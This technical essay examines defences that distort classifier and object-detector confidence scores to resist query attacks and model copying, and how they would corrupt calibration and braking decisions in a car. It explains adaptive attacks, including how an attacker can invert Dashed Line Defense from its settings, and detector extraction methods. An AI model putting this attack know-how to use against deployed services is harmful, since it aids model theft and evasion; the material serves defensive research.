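A label-preserving defence is harmless if the user needs only top-1 accuracy, but a controller also needs calibrated confidence. Suppose a defence lowers a calibrated 0.15 for "pedestrian" to 0.05 in 100 boxes, the same error as in the earlier braking example. The remaining 0.85 was for "background", so the labels don't change and top-1 accuracy stays at 85%. But with an action threshold of 0.10, the car now drives on all 100 times when it should brake, and 15 of those times there is a pedestrian ahead.

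Designers could measure much of this harm with the labelled test images they already use to compare accuracy before and after the defence. They could also use those images to compare the ECE and the share of predictions that cross a given action threshold.

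## Defences against adversarial queries

Chen and colleagues argue that one module can both obstruct score-based query attacks and give honest users more accurate confidence scores. Their defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), did both in their own tests. But they measured calibration for one version of AAA and recommended another against attackers who know about the defence. In 2026, two teams showed that such attackers can weaken the recommended version too. All the experiments in this section used image or text classifiers, so they don't directly show what would happen to a detector.

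### How AAA misleads an attacker

In a score-based query attack, the attacker usually keeps a small change to the image only if the margin falls. AAA keeps the label but reports a false margin, so a change that brings the attacker closer to success appears to increase the margin.

If AAA reversed the whole range of margins, the most certain predictions would look the most doubtful. It therefore divides the range into intervals of width $\tau$ and reverses the trend only inside each one. For a true margin $l$, the middle of the interval and the target for the reported margin are

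$$l_{\text{mid}} = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{l}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau, \qquad l_{\text{target}} = l_{\text{mid}} - \alpha\,(l - l_{\text{mid}}).$$

In the linear version, Chen and colleagues set $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, which reflects each margin about the midpoint of its interval. True margins of 5, 4, 2 and 1 become 1, 2, 4 and 5. An attacker who has lowered the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2 and discards the change.

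The linear version has a weakness at the edges of the intervals. As the true margin falls past 6, the reported margin drops from 12 to 0, and a jump that large can give the defence away. Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second version that follows a smooth wave:

$$l_{\text{target}} = l - \alpha\tau \sin\!\left(\pi\left(1 - \frac{2(l - l_{\text{mid}})}{\tau}\right)\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, true margins of 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5 and 0 become 6, 0.3, 3, 5.7 and 0. A simple search that starts at 6 gets stuck in the dip near 4.5.

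### One objective for two jobs

AAA also computes a target for the confidence score, $p_{\text{target}}$, by applying temperature scaling to the original logits. It then adjusts the logits $z$ in 100 small steps to minimise

$$\bigl|\,\text{margin}(z) - l_{\text{target}}\,\bigr| + \beta\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}(z) - p_{\text{target}}\,\bigr|,$$

where $\text{conf}(z)$ is the highest probability after the softmax. The first term produces the false margin. The second pulls the confidence towards its calibrated value, and $\beta$, which Chen and colleagues set to 5, determines how much that matters. The adjustment lengthened processing from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds per image.

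The software can often meet both targets because the margin involves only two classes. It can keep the gap between them fixed and move probability to or from the others. With 1,000 classes, a margin of 6 allows any top probability from 0.29 to 0.998.

At small margins, though, the two terms can conflict. A reported margin of $m$ limits the top probability to $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Suppose one of ten classes leads by 5 and the calibrated confidence is 0.95. The linear version sets a target margin of 1, which limits the confidence to 0.73. Reporting 0.95 would require a margin of at least 2.94 and add 1.94 to the objective, while reporting 0.73 adds only 1.1. The objective is therefore lowest at 0.73.

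A less certain image might have a margin of 3.5 and a calibrated confidence of 0.85. Its target margin is 2.5, which allows a confidence of 0.85, so AAA can meet both targets. This image then ends up with a higher score than the more certain one. AAA preserves the label but not always the order of confidence scores between images.

This conflict almost disappears when the true margin is above 6. The target margin is then also at least 6, so with ten classes the top probability is at least 0.978. AAA can therefore protect a network whose margins are mostly large while barely changing its confidence.

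### What happened to calibration

Chen and colleagues compared the linear version with two older defences, adversarial training and random input noise. Adversarial training trains a network on images altered to fool it. Random input noise changes each image slightly before the network classifies it, which makes the attacker's feedback unreliable. In the table, "accuracy under attack" is the accuracy remaining after a strong standard attack with 2,500 queries per image.

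| Classifier and measure (%) | No defence | Adversarial training | Random input noise | AAA, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ECE | 3.52 | 11.00 | 6.32 | 2.46 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 94.8 | 87.0 | 91.1 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | 0.1 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 80.6 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50: ECE | 5.42 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.30 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50: accuracy | 77.1 | 66.3 | 75.3 | 77.2 |
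| ImageNet, WideResNet-50: accuracy under attack | 9.3 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 62.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101: ECE | 8.37 | 5.74 | 8.93 | 7.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101: accuracy | 78.2 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-101: accuracy under attack | 11.7 | 51.5 | 48.2 | 65.8 |

AAA lowered the ECE of all three networks without reducing their accuracy. Adversarial training tripled ECE on CIFAR-10 but lowered it on ImageNet, and gave a lower ECE than AAA on ResNeXt-101.

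Chen and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks tend to report lower confidence, which makes sense because their training images lie close to the point where the label changes. If the whole 11% calibration error on CIFAR-10 was underconfidence, the network's confidence averaged 76% while its accuracy was 87%. The undefended ImageNet networks were probably overconfident, in which case lowering their confidence would have brought it closer to their accuracy.

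Random noise raised the ECE by 0.4 to 2.8 points in all three cases, probably because the network made more mistakes on noisy images but stayed almost as confident.

The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling on its own, so it doesn't show whether AAA's false margins worsen calibration. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) compares AAA with temperature scaling alone on other networks. The table shows the ECE figures from that paper before any attack.

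| Network and images | No correction (%) | Temperature scaling (%) | AAA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, German traffic signs | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 6.4 | 1.4 | 10.6 |
| Vision transformer, Caltech-101 | 13.7 | 3.0 | 18.9 |

AAA was worse than temperature scaling in every row and worse than no correction in four of the five. The uncorrected figures are averages over several trained networks and the others appear to come from one, so the small differences may be noise, though the large ones for the vision transformer probably aren't. The transformer was less confident to begin with, so more of its margins probably fell in the range where AAA's two terms conflict. A different interval width might have suited it better.

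In Chen and colleagues' own tests, wider intervals, a stronger reversal or a smaller $\beta$ improved protection but raised the ECE, though it mostly stayed below that of the undefended network. AAA can improve both calibration and protection over an uncorrected network, but engineers who already use temperature scaling may have to give up some calibration to get the protection.

### Attackers who know about the defence

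An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. Chen and colleagues tested two such attacks on CIFAR-10, with 100 queries per image. With the linear version of the defence, accuracy fell from 81.4% under the ordinary attack to 57.3% under the stronger adaptive one. With the sine version it fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%, and they recommend that version against adaptive attackers. They also argue that adaptive attacks are hard to mount in practice, because an attacker would first have to use queries to find out which defence is running.

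Fu and colleagues tested the sine version on ImageNet with 2,500 queries and an attack better suited to its repeating pattern. Switching from the ordinary attack to this one lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% on the RegNet-Y network, from 52.4% to 36.8% on WideResNet-50, and from 70.5% to 56.3% on MaxViT-T. The linear version's accuracy fell much further, from 79.9% to 17.5% on RegNet-Y.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) also introduces an adaptive attack on the sine version, and reports that it raised attack success by more than 35%. Both teams exploited the fact that, within any stretch of AAA's curve, the reported margin is a smooth function of the true one, so an attacker can still use it to choose a search direction.

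These results weaken the case for AAA as a combined solution. Chen and colleagues report ECE only for the linear version, which is easier to defeat than the sine version. The sine version's ECE can't be inferred from those figures because its margins follow a different curve.

### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues' alternative, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), breaks up the smooth curve. It again divides margins into intervals of width $\tau$, but inside each interval it switches back and forth between a rising line and a falling one. If the interval starts at $b$, the reported margin is

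$$D(l) = \begin{cases} b + h\tau + (1-h)(l-b) & \text{on the upper line,} \\ b + h\tau - h\,(l-b) & \text{on the lower line.} \end{cases}$$

The constant $h$ sets the height at which the two lines meet. Fu and colleagues use $\tau = 6$ and $h = 0.3$, and cut each interval into strips 0.12 wide that alternate between the lines.

Suppose an attacker lowers the true margin from 2.0 to 1.9. The first value lies on the upper line and the second on the lower one, so the reported margin falls from 3.2 to 1.23. The attacker accepts this change and then gets stuck, because further progress looks like failure. True margins of 1.7 and 1.65 give reported margins of 2.99 and 1.31, both above 1.23. Searching for higher margins instead doesn't help, because the two lines then swap roles.

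DLD gets the reported margin by changing only the top class's logit. For an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, it raises the confidence from 0.84 to 0.95. If a tiny change to the image lowers the top logit to 3.9, the confidence before DLD is 0.83, and DLD lowers it to 0.71. Two almost identical images can therefore receive very different scores.

Fu and colleagues show that the reported margin never differs from the true one by more than $\tau$. At their settings, it can be up to 1.8 too high or almost 6 too low, so the bound still allows large errors in confidence. For example, with the other two logits still at 2 and 1, a true margin of 5.9 gives a confidence of 0.996. DLD changes the reported margin to 0.03, which lowers the confidence to 0.43 without changing the label.

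The table shows accuracy under the most successful of four attacks, one ordinary and three adaptive. It covers only images that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Defence in Fu and colleagues' test | WideResNet-50 (%) | RegNet-Y (%) | MaxViT-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Random input noise, stronger setting | 53.1 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| AAA, linear | 22.2 | 17.5 | 40.6 |
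| AAA, sine | 36.8 | 41.5 | 56.3 |
| DLD | 60.9 | 66.3 | 81.4 |

DLD had the best worst-case result on all three networks, followed by random noise and then both versions of AAA. But Fu and colleagues chose the attacks used to test their own defence, DLD, as Chen and colleagues had for AAA. The sine version of AAA also looked safe until other teams examined it.

They also prove a limit for a random variant of DLD that chooses the upper line with probability $p$. If every step changes the true margin by less than $\epsilon$ and the search starts from a margin of at least $\tau$, an ordinary attack succeeds with a probability of at most

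$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor},$$

even with unlimited queries. With $p = 0.5$, $\tau = 6$ and $\epsilon = 1$, that is 1 in 32. In the experiments, the ordinary attack succeeded on between 9% and 28% of images. This doesn't contradict the proof, because real images can start with smaller margins and real attacks can take larger steps.

Fu and colleagues report no ECE or other measure of calibration in the paper or its appendix. They acknowledge that DLD distorts the scores and recommend a larger $\tau$ when exact scores matter less. One of their tests suggests that less distortion might be enough. Protection weakened only when more than 90% of each interval lay on the upper line, where the reported margin is at most 1.8 too high. However, the remaining 10% could still produce scores that are far too low.

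### Newer defences of the same kind

Dashtbani and colleagues propose random logit scaling, which multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query. This never changes the label, and it amounts to temperature scaling with a random temperature. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) tested a version that draws the number uniformly between 0.5 and 10. For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the reported confidence could be anything from 0.63 to almost 1. About 95% of the draws are above 1, which sharpens the scores, so I expect an overconfident network to become more overconfident.

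Javeri and colleagues' own method, the Gradient Confusion Defense, calculates which change to the image would lower the margin. It then looks for output probabilities that point the attacker in a different direction, while keeping the predicted label unchanged and limiting the distortion. The method needs the network's internal derivatives and adds about 15% to the processing time.

On a vision transformer, the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images with this defence, 36.2% with random scaling and 40.5% with AAA's sine version. These attacks may not have been the hardest test of the new defence, because an ordinary attack in the same paper succeeded against it on 33.8% of images with the same network. The comparison doesn't include DLD.

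The extra protection came with more distortion. The L1 distance between the original and reported probabilities averaged 0.58, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.33 for random scaling. At a distance of 0.58, one class's probability can change by up to 0.29. Javeri and colleagues measure attack success, the number of queries and lost accuracy, but not whether the new scores match the frequency of correct answers.

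### Robustness that disappears after recalibration

Poor calibration can also make a model look more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) divided the logits of a film-review classifier by a very small temperature. This raised the classifier's average confidence from 97.1% to 99.98% without changing any of its predicted labels. Its accuracy under one common attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%.

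The altered reviews that could fool the original classifier could still fool the overconfident one. The attack failed to find them because nearly every input now had a score close to 1, so small changes to the text gave little feedback. When Raina and colleagues recalibrated the scores before running the attack, accuracy under attack fell back to 17.8%. Extreme underconfidence also gave some false protection, though less.

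A training method can miscalibrate a classifier by accident and make it look more robust than it is. One method of adversarial training produced a classifier that was almost 100% confident and had 56.5% accuracy under the same attack, but its accuracy fell to 18.4% after recalibration. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend that every test of robustness include a version with rescaled confidence. They also found that training at a high temperature gave a smaller gain that survived recalibration. It raised accuracy under that attack from 18.8% to 26.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy by one percentage point.

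AAA and DLD are harder to undo than a single temperature because their distortion varies with the margin. But they too leave the underlying weakness in place, and Chen and colleagues say that AAA doesn't improve worst-case robustness. In their appendix, an attack that used only labels cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.8% to 10.4% with the largest image changes they tested. AAA kept 63.5% accuracy against a score-based attack with changes of that size, but it should do almost nothing against the label-only attack because it doesn't alter the labels. With changes 60% as large, the label-only attack barely worked, so AAA is most useful when attackers can make only small changes.

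### Attacks on the confidence score itself

An attacker can do damage by changing a model's confidence without changing its prediction. Obadinma and colleagues studied small image changes that do this. The most harmful type raises confidence in wrong predictions and lowers it in correct ones.

In the extreme case, every wrong answer has a confidence of 1 and every correct one has the lowest confidence that can still win, which is $1/K$ with $K$ classes. For a model with accuracy $q$, the ECE is then

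$$(1-q) \times 1 + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

With 100 classes and 88% accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) could in theory reach 99%. The attacks tested did not reach that limit, but they were severe. On German traffic signs, they raised the ECE of an undefended ResNet-50 from 1.9% to 41.9% and lowered its average confidence from 98% to 60%. Its accuracy stayed at 97%, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the attacks. Existing methods for detecting adversarial images were also less reliable against these attacks than against ordinary ones.

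Obadinma and colleagues tested several defences on the same type of network, including one of their own. Their defence, compression scaling, moves low confidence scores into a higher, narrower range.

| ECE of ResNet-50 after the attack (%) | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.6 | 39.7 | 41.9 |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial training | 43.1 | 7.9 | 16.0 |
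| AAA | 22.5 | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| Compression scaling | 21.8 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

Temperature scaling gave almost no protection. AAA did much better, which is a point in favour of combining the two jobs in one module. It gives the attacker misleading feedback, which makes both the confidence and the label harder to manipulate. Even so, its ECE rose from 2.3% to 7.1% on traffic signs and from 3.8% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100. The attack also wasn't adapted to AAA, so an attacker who knew about the defence might do more damage.

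Compression scaling works partly because these classifiers are usually right, so a low score more often indicates an attack than a mistake. It would be a poor choice where low scores are often justified, because it would raise the justified scores too.

### Accurate confidence and adaptive resistance together

None of these experiments shows accurate confidence and strong resistance to adaptive attacks in the same version of a defence. AAA's linear version comes closest on calibration and DLD on resistance. Nobody has shown that the two goals are incompatible.

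In principle, engineers could correct the distorted scores by fitting an isotonic regression to the defended model's scores on labelled images. The corrected scores would be roughly calibrated on ordinary images by construction. Much of the feedback that misleads an attacker should remain, because isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores.

Scores recalibrated after a defence would still be less informative than the originals. Suppose a defence gives the same score to 90 images on which the model is right 99% of the time and 10 on which it is right half the time. The calibrated score for all 100 is 0.94, which is correct on average but doesn't distinguish the 10 doubtful images from the rest. The recalibration would also hold only for ordinary images, since an attacker could still manipulate individual scores.

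A convincing test would measure one fixed version of a defence for ECE on ordinary images, ECE under attacks on confidence, and accuracy under adaptive attacks designed by another team. Temperature scaling alone should be the baseline for calibration. Fu and colleagues have published their code, but their 1,000 test images are unsuitable for measuring calibration. The undefended network classified all of them correctly, and DLD keeps its labels, so any confidence below 1 would count as underconfidence. The test also needs images that the network misclassifies.

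## What such a defence would do to a detector that feeds a controller

There appears to be no published test of a label-preserving score defence on an object detector, with or without a controller behind it. The claims below about braking are therefore inferred from the defences' formulas. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, by Li, Pu and colleagues, reports the nearest experiment. It adapts the component of adaptive misinformation that spots unusual queries from classifiers to detectors. The component wrongly flagged between 40% and 65% of simulated honest users. In the full defence, a flagged query gets a deliberately wrong answer.

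### Two outcomes leave no slack

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) can often report a false margin and an accurate confidence together by moving probability to or from the classes outside the top two. With $K$ classes, a margin of $m$ allows any top probability in the range

$$\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

With only two outcomes, "object" and "background", the margin determines the confidence exactly, so a defence can't change one without changing the other.

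| Classes, including background | Possible confidence at a margin of 3 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| 11 | 0.67 to 0.95 |
| 81 | 0.20 to 0.95 |

In a detector that uses the sigmoid, each score is a separate yes-or-no prediction, so changing its margin always changes its confidence, however many classes there are. On such a detector, AAA's linear version would turn true margins of 5 and 1 into 1 and 5, so a confidence of 0.993 would become 0.73 and vice versa. AAA's calibration term penalises this, but at its published weight the objective is still lowest at the false margins.

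Even where there is slack, it helps only a controller that reads only the top score. Because the probabilities sum to one, changing the top score also changes others, and this may raise or lower the probability of "pedestrian" when the top label is "background".

With only two outcomes, "object" and "background", a label-preserving defence has to keep the object probability at 0.5 or above for every box labelled "object" and at 0.5 or below for every box labelled "background". A controller with a threshold of exactly 0.5 would therefore make the same decisions as before, apart from ties. That threshold is right when a miss and a needless stop are equally bad, which is rarely true when the object is a pedestrian.

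### Dashed Line Defense on a detector

The table shows Dashed Line Defense (DLD) applied to a detector with two outcomes, using the same interval width (6) and meeting height (0.3) as Fu and colleagues. The margin is how far the leading label is ahead of the other.

| Label | Margin | True score for "object" | Reported score for "object" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 4.9 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Object | 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.574 |
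| Object | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Background | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Background | 1.73 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Background | 5.0 | 0.007 | 0.43 |

The first two detections are almost identical, but a controller that stops at 0.9 would stop for only one of them. (Another passage of the paper places DLD's alternating strips the other way round, which would roughly swap those two results.)

The lower rows matter more to a car with the earlier losses of 1 and 9, which give an action threshold of 0.10. As in the first braking example, the car would drive on towards the object with a true probability of 0.15. It would also brake for the box with a true probability of 0.007, where the expected loss from driving on was only 0.06.

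No single new threshold fixes this. A threshold low enough to accept the object reported at 0.574 also accepts the doubtful one reported at 0.85. A controller that brakes for the object reported at 0.05 would also have to brake for the box reported at 0.43, which is almost certainly empty. Isotonic regression can't help either, because it never reverses the order of two scores.

A controller that knows the settings can undo the distortion completely, because no two true margins give the same reported one. Within the first interval, the upper line produces only reported margins above 1.8 and the lower line only those at or below it. If $D$ is the reported margin, the true one is

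$$l = \begin{cases} (D - 1.8)/0.7 & \text{if } D > 1.8, \\ (1.8 - D)/0.3 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reported 0.574 has a margin of 0.3, which converts back to 5.0. This calculation requires the interval width and the meeting height, but not the strip positions.

An attacker who learns or guesses those two numbers can do the same calculation. The attacker takes the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities to get the reported margin, then applies the formula. Fu and colleagues didn't include this attack among their four, and their published code contains the default settings. Anyone who relies on DLD should at least choose other values and keep them secret.

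Other defences are harder for a controller to undo. In Javeri and colleagues' comparison on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, AAA and random logit scaling left at least one output essentially unchanged. Their own Gradient Confusion Defense moved every output by an L1 distance between 0.07 and 1.25. Its distortion depends on the network's internal derivatives for each image, so a controller would need more than two constants to reverse it.

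### Cut-offs, duplicates, fusion and tracks

The damage depends on where in the pipeline the defence sits. Suppose it comes straight after the network, before the software shortens the list of boxes. With a cut-off of 0.3, about half of the background boxes with true scores between 0.0025 and 0.04 would pass, because DLD's lower line raises their scores above the cut-off. If 200 of a detector's 1,000 initial predictions fall in that range, about 100 phantom objects would pass. The cut-off would also remove the possible pedestrian with a true score of 0.45, because its reported score is 0.15.

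Duplicate removal would also go wrong. If a well-fitting box has a true score of 0.993 and a badly fitting one around the same person has 0.55, the defence could report these scores as 0.574 and 0.85. Non-maximum suppression would then keep the badly fitting box and delete the good one.

Both problems disappear if the defence runs last, on the finished list of detections. Running it there weakens the protection only slightly, because an outsider sees only that list. But fusion, tracking and braking come after this step, so they would still receive the distorted scores.

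In sensor fusion, lowering the camera's confidence from 0.993 to 0.574 cuts the corresponding odds by a factor of 110. If the radar's probability is 0.3 and the prior is even, the combined probability falls from 0.98 to 0.37.

A tracker would receive scores that jump from frame to frame while the image barely changes. For example, a tracker might start a track after three successive scores above 0.6. For a pedestrian whose true margin wavers around 5, this takes three frames with clean scores. If each frame is equally likely to fall on either of DLD's lines, independently of the others, it takes 14 frames on average. At 30 frames per second, a car moving at 12 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in that time instead of 1.2.

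### Who can see the scores

Chen and colleagues designed AAA for settings such as paid online services, where users and attackers receive the same output. Hosted detectors do face attacks. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) describes an attack that makes a detector report nonexistent objects until the system is too overloaded to respond, and reports that it applies to Google Cloud's public vision services. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) removes detections by changing the pixels that cause them. In 62% of cases, some of those pixels were outside the detector's box, so an attacker may not need to change the object itself.

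Inside a vehicle, the scores normally pass between components that the manufacturer controls. Distorting them there would harm the controller without hindering anyone, unless an outsider can read that link. Where outsiders do need access, the manufacturer could separate the scores they receive from those the controller receives in several ways.

- **Two outputs.** The detector sends clean scores to the controller and a distorted copy to the outside interface. The controller needs no secret settings and works exactly as before.
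- **One reversible output.** Everyone receives distorted scores and the controller undoes the distortion. This works for DLD but not for rounding, which destroys information, or for random noise that the controller can't reproduce.
- **Clean scores for trusted accounts.** A remote service recognises the carmaker's vehicles and leaves their scores alone. A car that the service fails to recognise would receive distorted scores while driving.

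Producing two outputs, a clean one for the controller and a distorted one for outsiders, is the safest of these options for a controller, because a lost key or a wrong setting can't corrupt its input. It still fails when the outsider is another car. In UNCAP, a planning method for cooperating vehicles, each car fuses the class confidences that the others send. If a car sent the distorted copy, the error would affect its neighbour's braking decision. If it sent the clean copy, every neighbour would receive the scores the defence was meant to hide.

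An attacker with physical access to a device can also get around the separation. Someone who buys a car or a smart camera can open it and may be able to read the clean scores from the internal link, or the settings that undo the distortion. If the detector runs on the device, they may be able to copy the network itself, which makes extraction by queries unnecessary. One device could expose the model used by a whole fleet. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips make this harder, but once someone has copied the network, the provider can't revoke their access as it could with a stolen account.

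### Copying a detector without its scores

Hiding a classifier's probabilities often makes it harder to copy. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) found that existing copying methods did far worse when the service returned only labels. A detector reveals more than a classifier because every output contains the positions of all the objects in the image.

In *MEAOD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) copied detectors with 10,000 queries. The attacker starts with unlabelled images of the right kind, such as street scenes, and sends the detector the ones where the current copy is least certain about class or position. A second batch of images from the web fills in rare classes. The copy then trains on the returned boxes as if people had drawn them.

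The copies reached between 65% and 85% of the original's mean average precision at an overlap of 0.5, including on driving data. Copies made with randomly chosen images reached 55% to 72%. Not knowing the original's architecture made little difference. Training a copy took about 28 hours, compared with 80 to 127 for the originals.

In this attack, the attacker uses the confidence score only as a filter, discarding boxes below a limit and training on the rest with the detector's ordinary loss. Distorted scores can therefore hurt the copy only by making the attacker keep or drop the wrong boxes. Li, Shi and colleagues accordingly suggest a defence that randomly gives some high-confidence detections a low score, though they concede that it may affect regular users. In a car, this defence would sometimes hide a pedestrian whom the detector had found with near certainty.

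Koda and Morikawa went further in *Bounding-box Watermarking* and returned no scores. The table shows the same precision measure for the original detector, for a copy trained on its boxes and labels, and for a network the same size as the copy trained on human labels for the same images.

| Koda and Morikawa's test (%) | Original | Copy | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, everyday objects | 70.8 | 67.4 | 71.4 |
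| Traffic signs and lights | 96.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| COCO subset | 64.8 | 52.3 | 53.1 |

The VOC copy needed only about 2,300 images. On the other two datasets, the copy did about as well as human labels allowed, so most of its shortfall probably came from fewer images or a smaller network. But the images had to be suitable. When the attacker of the VOC model used COCO images instead, the copy's score fell to 39.6%.

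These results weaken the case for distorting a detector's scores to prevent copying, because an attacker who has images of street scenes can copy the detector without using its scores, but a controller needs them.

Membership inference on detectors uses the predicted boxes as well as their scores. Park and Kang (2020), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Object Detection Models*, drew a detector's predicted boxes on a blank canvas, with brighter boxes for higher scores, and trained a network to recognise the patterns that training images produce. Boxes tend to cluster more tightly around objects the detector has trained on. The attack was right 71% of the time against an SSD detector and 67% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 50% for guessing.

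A score defence would change the brightness of the boxes but not their positions. Park and Kang instead propose two changes to training. Dropout reduces overfitting, and differentially private training limits the influence of any one example. Their attacker could also switch off duplicate removal to see the full spread of boxes, but a provider could choose not to offer that setting.

### Protection that leaves the scores alone

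Query monitoring looks for customers who behave like copiers. Detectors return little useful information for unrelated images, so a copier has to send relevant images that cover as many kinds of object as possible. OSD, the method of Li, Pu and colleagues, therefore keeps about 20,000 reference points in the detector's feature space and flags a user whose queries cover them unusually fast.

The defence then tests the suspect by randomly shifting the boxes of large objects. A copy trained on those boxes gets worse at finding large objects, so an attacker who uses it to choose further images will send fewer images containing them. The kind of images an honest user sends shouldn't change.

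OSD classified 86% to 100% of simulated users correctly and wrongly flagged at most 10% of honest users. When it detected the attackers, their copies had reached only 7% to 14% of the original's precision. Monitoring increased computing time by 10% to 23%. Attackers who knew the method and sent duller images lowered OSD's accuracy to 71% in the worst case.

The second step is the problem for a car, because large objects in an image are often the nearest ones, and a wrongly suspected vehicle would receive false positions for them. Skipping that step would leave the boxes intact but raise the share of wrongly suspected users to between 5% and 25%. OSD also relies on each attacker using only one account, but Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of campaigns to copy the company's language models through about 24,000 accounts.

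Watermarking doesn't stop copying, but it helps the owner prove that a model was copied. Koda and Morikawa's service slightly enlarges the boxes of one narrow group of objects, such as compact cars. A copy learns to enlarge the same boxes, and the owner later checks a suspect model for this. On VOC, enlarging the boxes of 2% of objects by 5% was enough to separate copies from independent models perfectly.

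Every customer receives the enlarged boxes, because the service can't tell who is copying. If a box is 5% too tall, a system that judges distance from its height would place a car 40 metres away at about 38. When an attacker restored 80% of the altered traffic-sign boxes, the test for the mark at 5% enlargement did no better than chance. The owner can also examine only a copy that someone makes available.

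Proof of work leaves both scores and boxes intact. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence in which the customer's computer has to solve a puzzle before it can read each answer. The computer must find a string whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, starts with $k$ zeros in binary, which takes $2^k$ attempts on average. The puzzles get harder as a customer's queries reveal more about the model. In tests on classifiers, the computation required rose by up to 100 times for attackers and at most doubled for ordinary users.

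The time needed to solve a proof-of-work puzzle is random, with a standard deviation about as large as its mean, which rules out proof of work for a braking loop. If a puzzle takes 10 milliseconds on average, about 4% take longer than the 33 milliseconds between video frames, so roughly one frame per second arrives late. Proof of work suits a system's external interface when the controller receives its own clean output from the detector.

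### When outsiders see only the decisions

A manufacturer could withhold scores and boxes and let outsiders see only what the system does. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) shows that decisions alone can sometimes reveal the model behind them. It studies systems that predict a cost for each option from some input and return the permitted combination with the lowest total predicted cost. One example recommends types of short video, with a limit on the total.

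Doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision unchanged, so nobody can recover the scale of the costs from decisions. But if the prediction model is linear and the constraints tie the options together, as a shared budget does, any linear model that agrees with every decision must equal the true one up to scale. If each option is a separate choice, the proof fails and decisions don't identify the model.

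The attack fits a model to the decisions seen so far, then sends inputs for which that model predicts a near tie, because a small error in the model would change its predicted decision there. In a synthetic test with ten input features and five options, the attack recovered the target model almost exactly after 3,000 queries.

Their defence sometimes returns a neighbouring decision when the system is close to a tie. The extra loss is at most proportional to the margin that counts as a near tie, and the attacker's error after 3,000 queries was higher with the defence than without it. However, they measure that loss with the system's own predictions, so if a car's probabilities are wrong, a decision that looks like a near tie may not be one.

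They tested no detectors, but a similar idea applies to a car whose braking threshold changes with speed. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 at walking pace and 0.10 at a higher speed, and the car drives on towards an object at walking pace but brakes for the same view at the higher speed. Someone who knows the thresholds learns that the car's probability lies between 0.10 and 0.25. Testing it at more speeds would narrow the range.

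### A test with the defence on and off

These defences change the output after the network has run, so engineers can record a detector's output once and replay it with and without the defence. Every decision then has an exact counterpart. They would need five versions:

1. The defence is off.
2. The defence is on and every limit stays as it was.
3. The defence is on and engineers have retuned every limit on separate data.
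4. The defence is on and the controller undoes it, where that is possible.
5. The defence affects only the outside output.

The fifth version should match the first exactly, and any difference means that distorted scores are reaching the controller.

For each version, engineers would count the needless stops and the misses and weight each by its cost, as in the tracking examples. The weighting matters because a defence could turn needless stops into misses without changing the total number of errors. Engineers should repeat the calculation for each cost ratio the car may face, such as 3, 9 and 99.

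Replay is an open-loop test, so versions that pass it would go on to a driving simulator, as in the calibration experiment proposed earlier.

The same detector also needs a security test against attackers who know the defence and its settings. One attacker should copy the detector using only its boxes and labels. If that copy is as good as one trained on undefended scores, the defence does not protect against copying, and any extra loss in braking needs another justification, such as resistance to query attacks.
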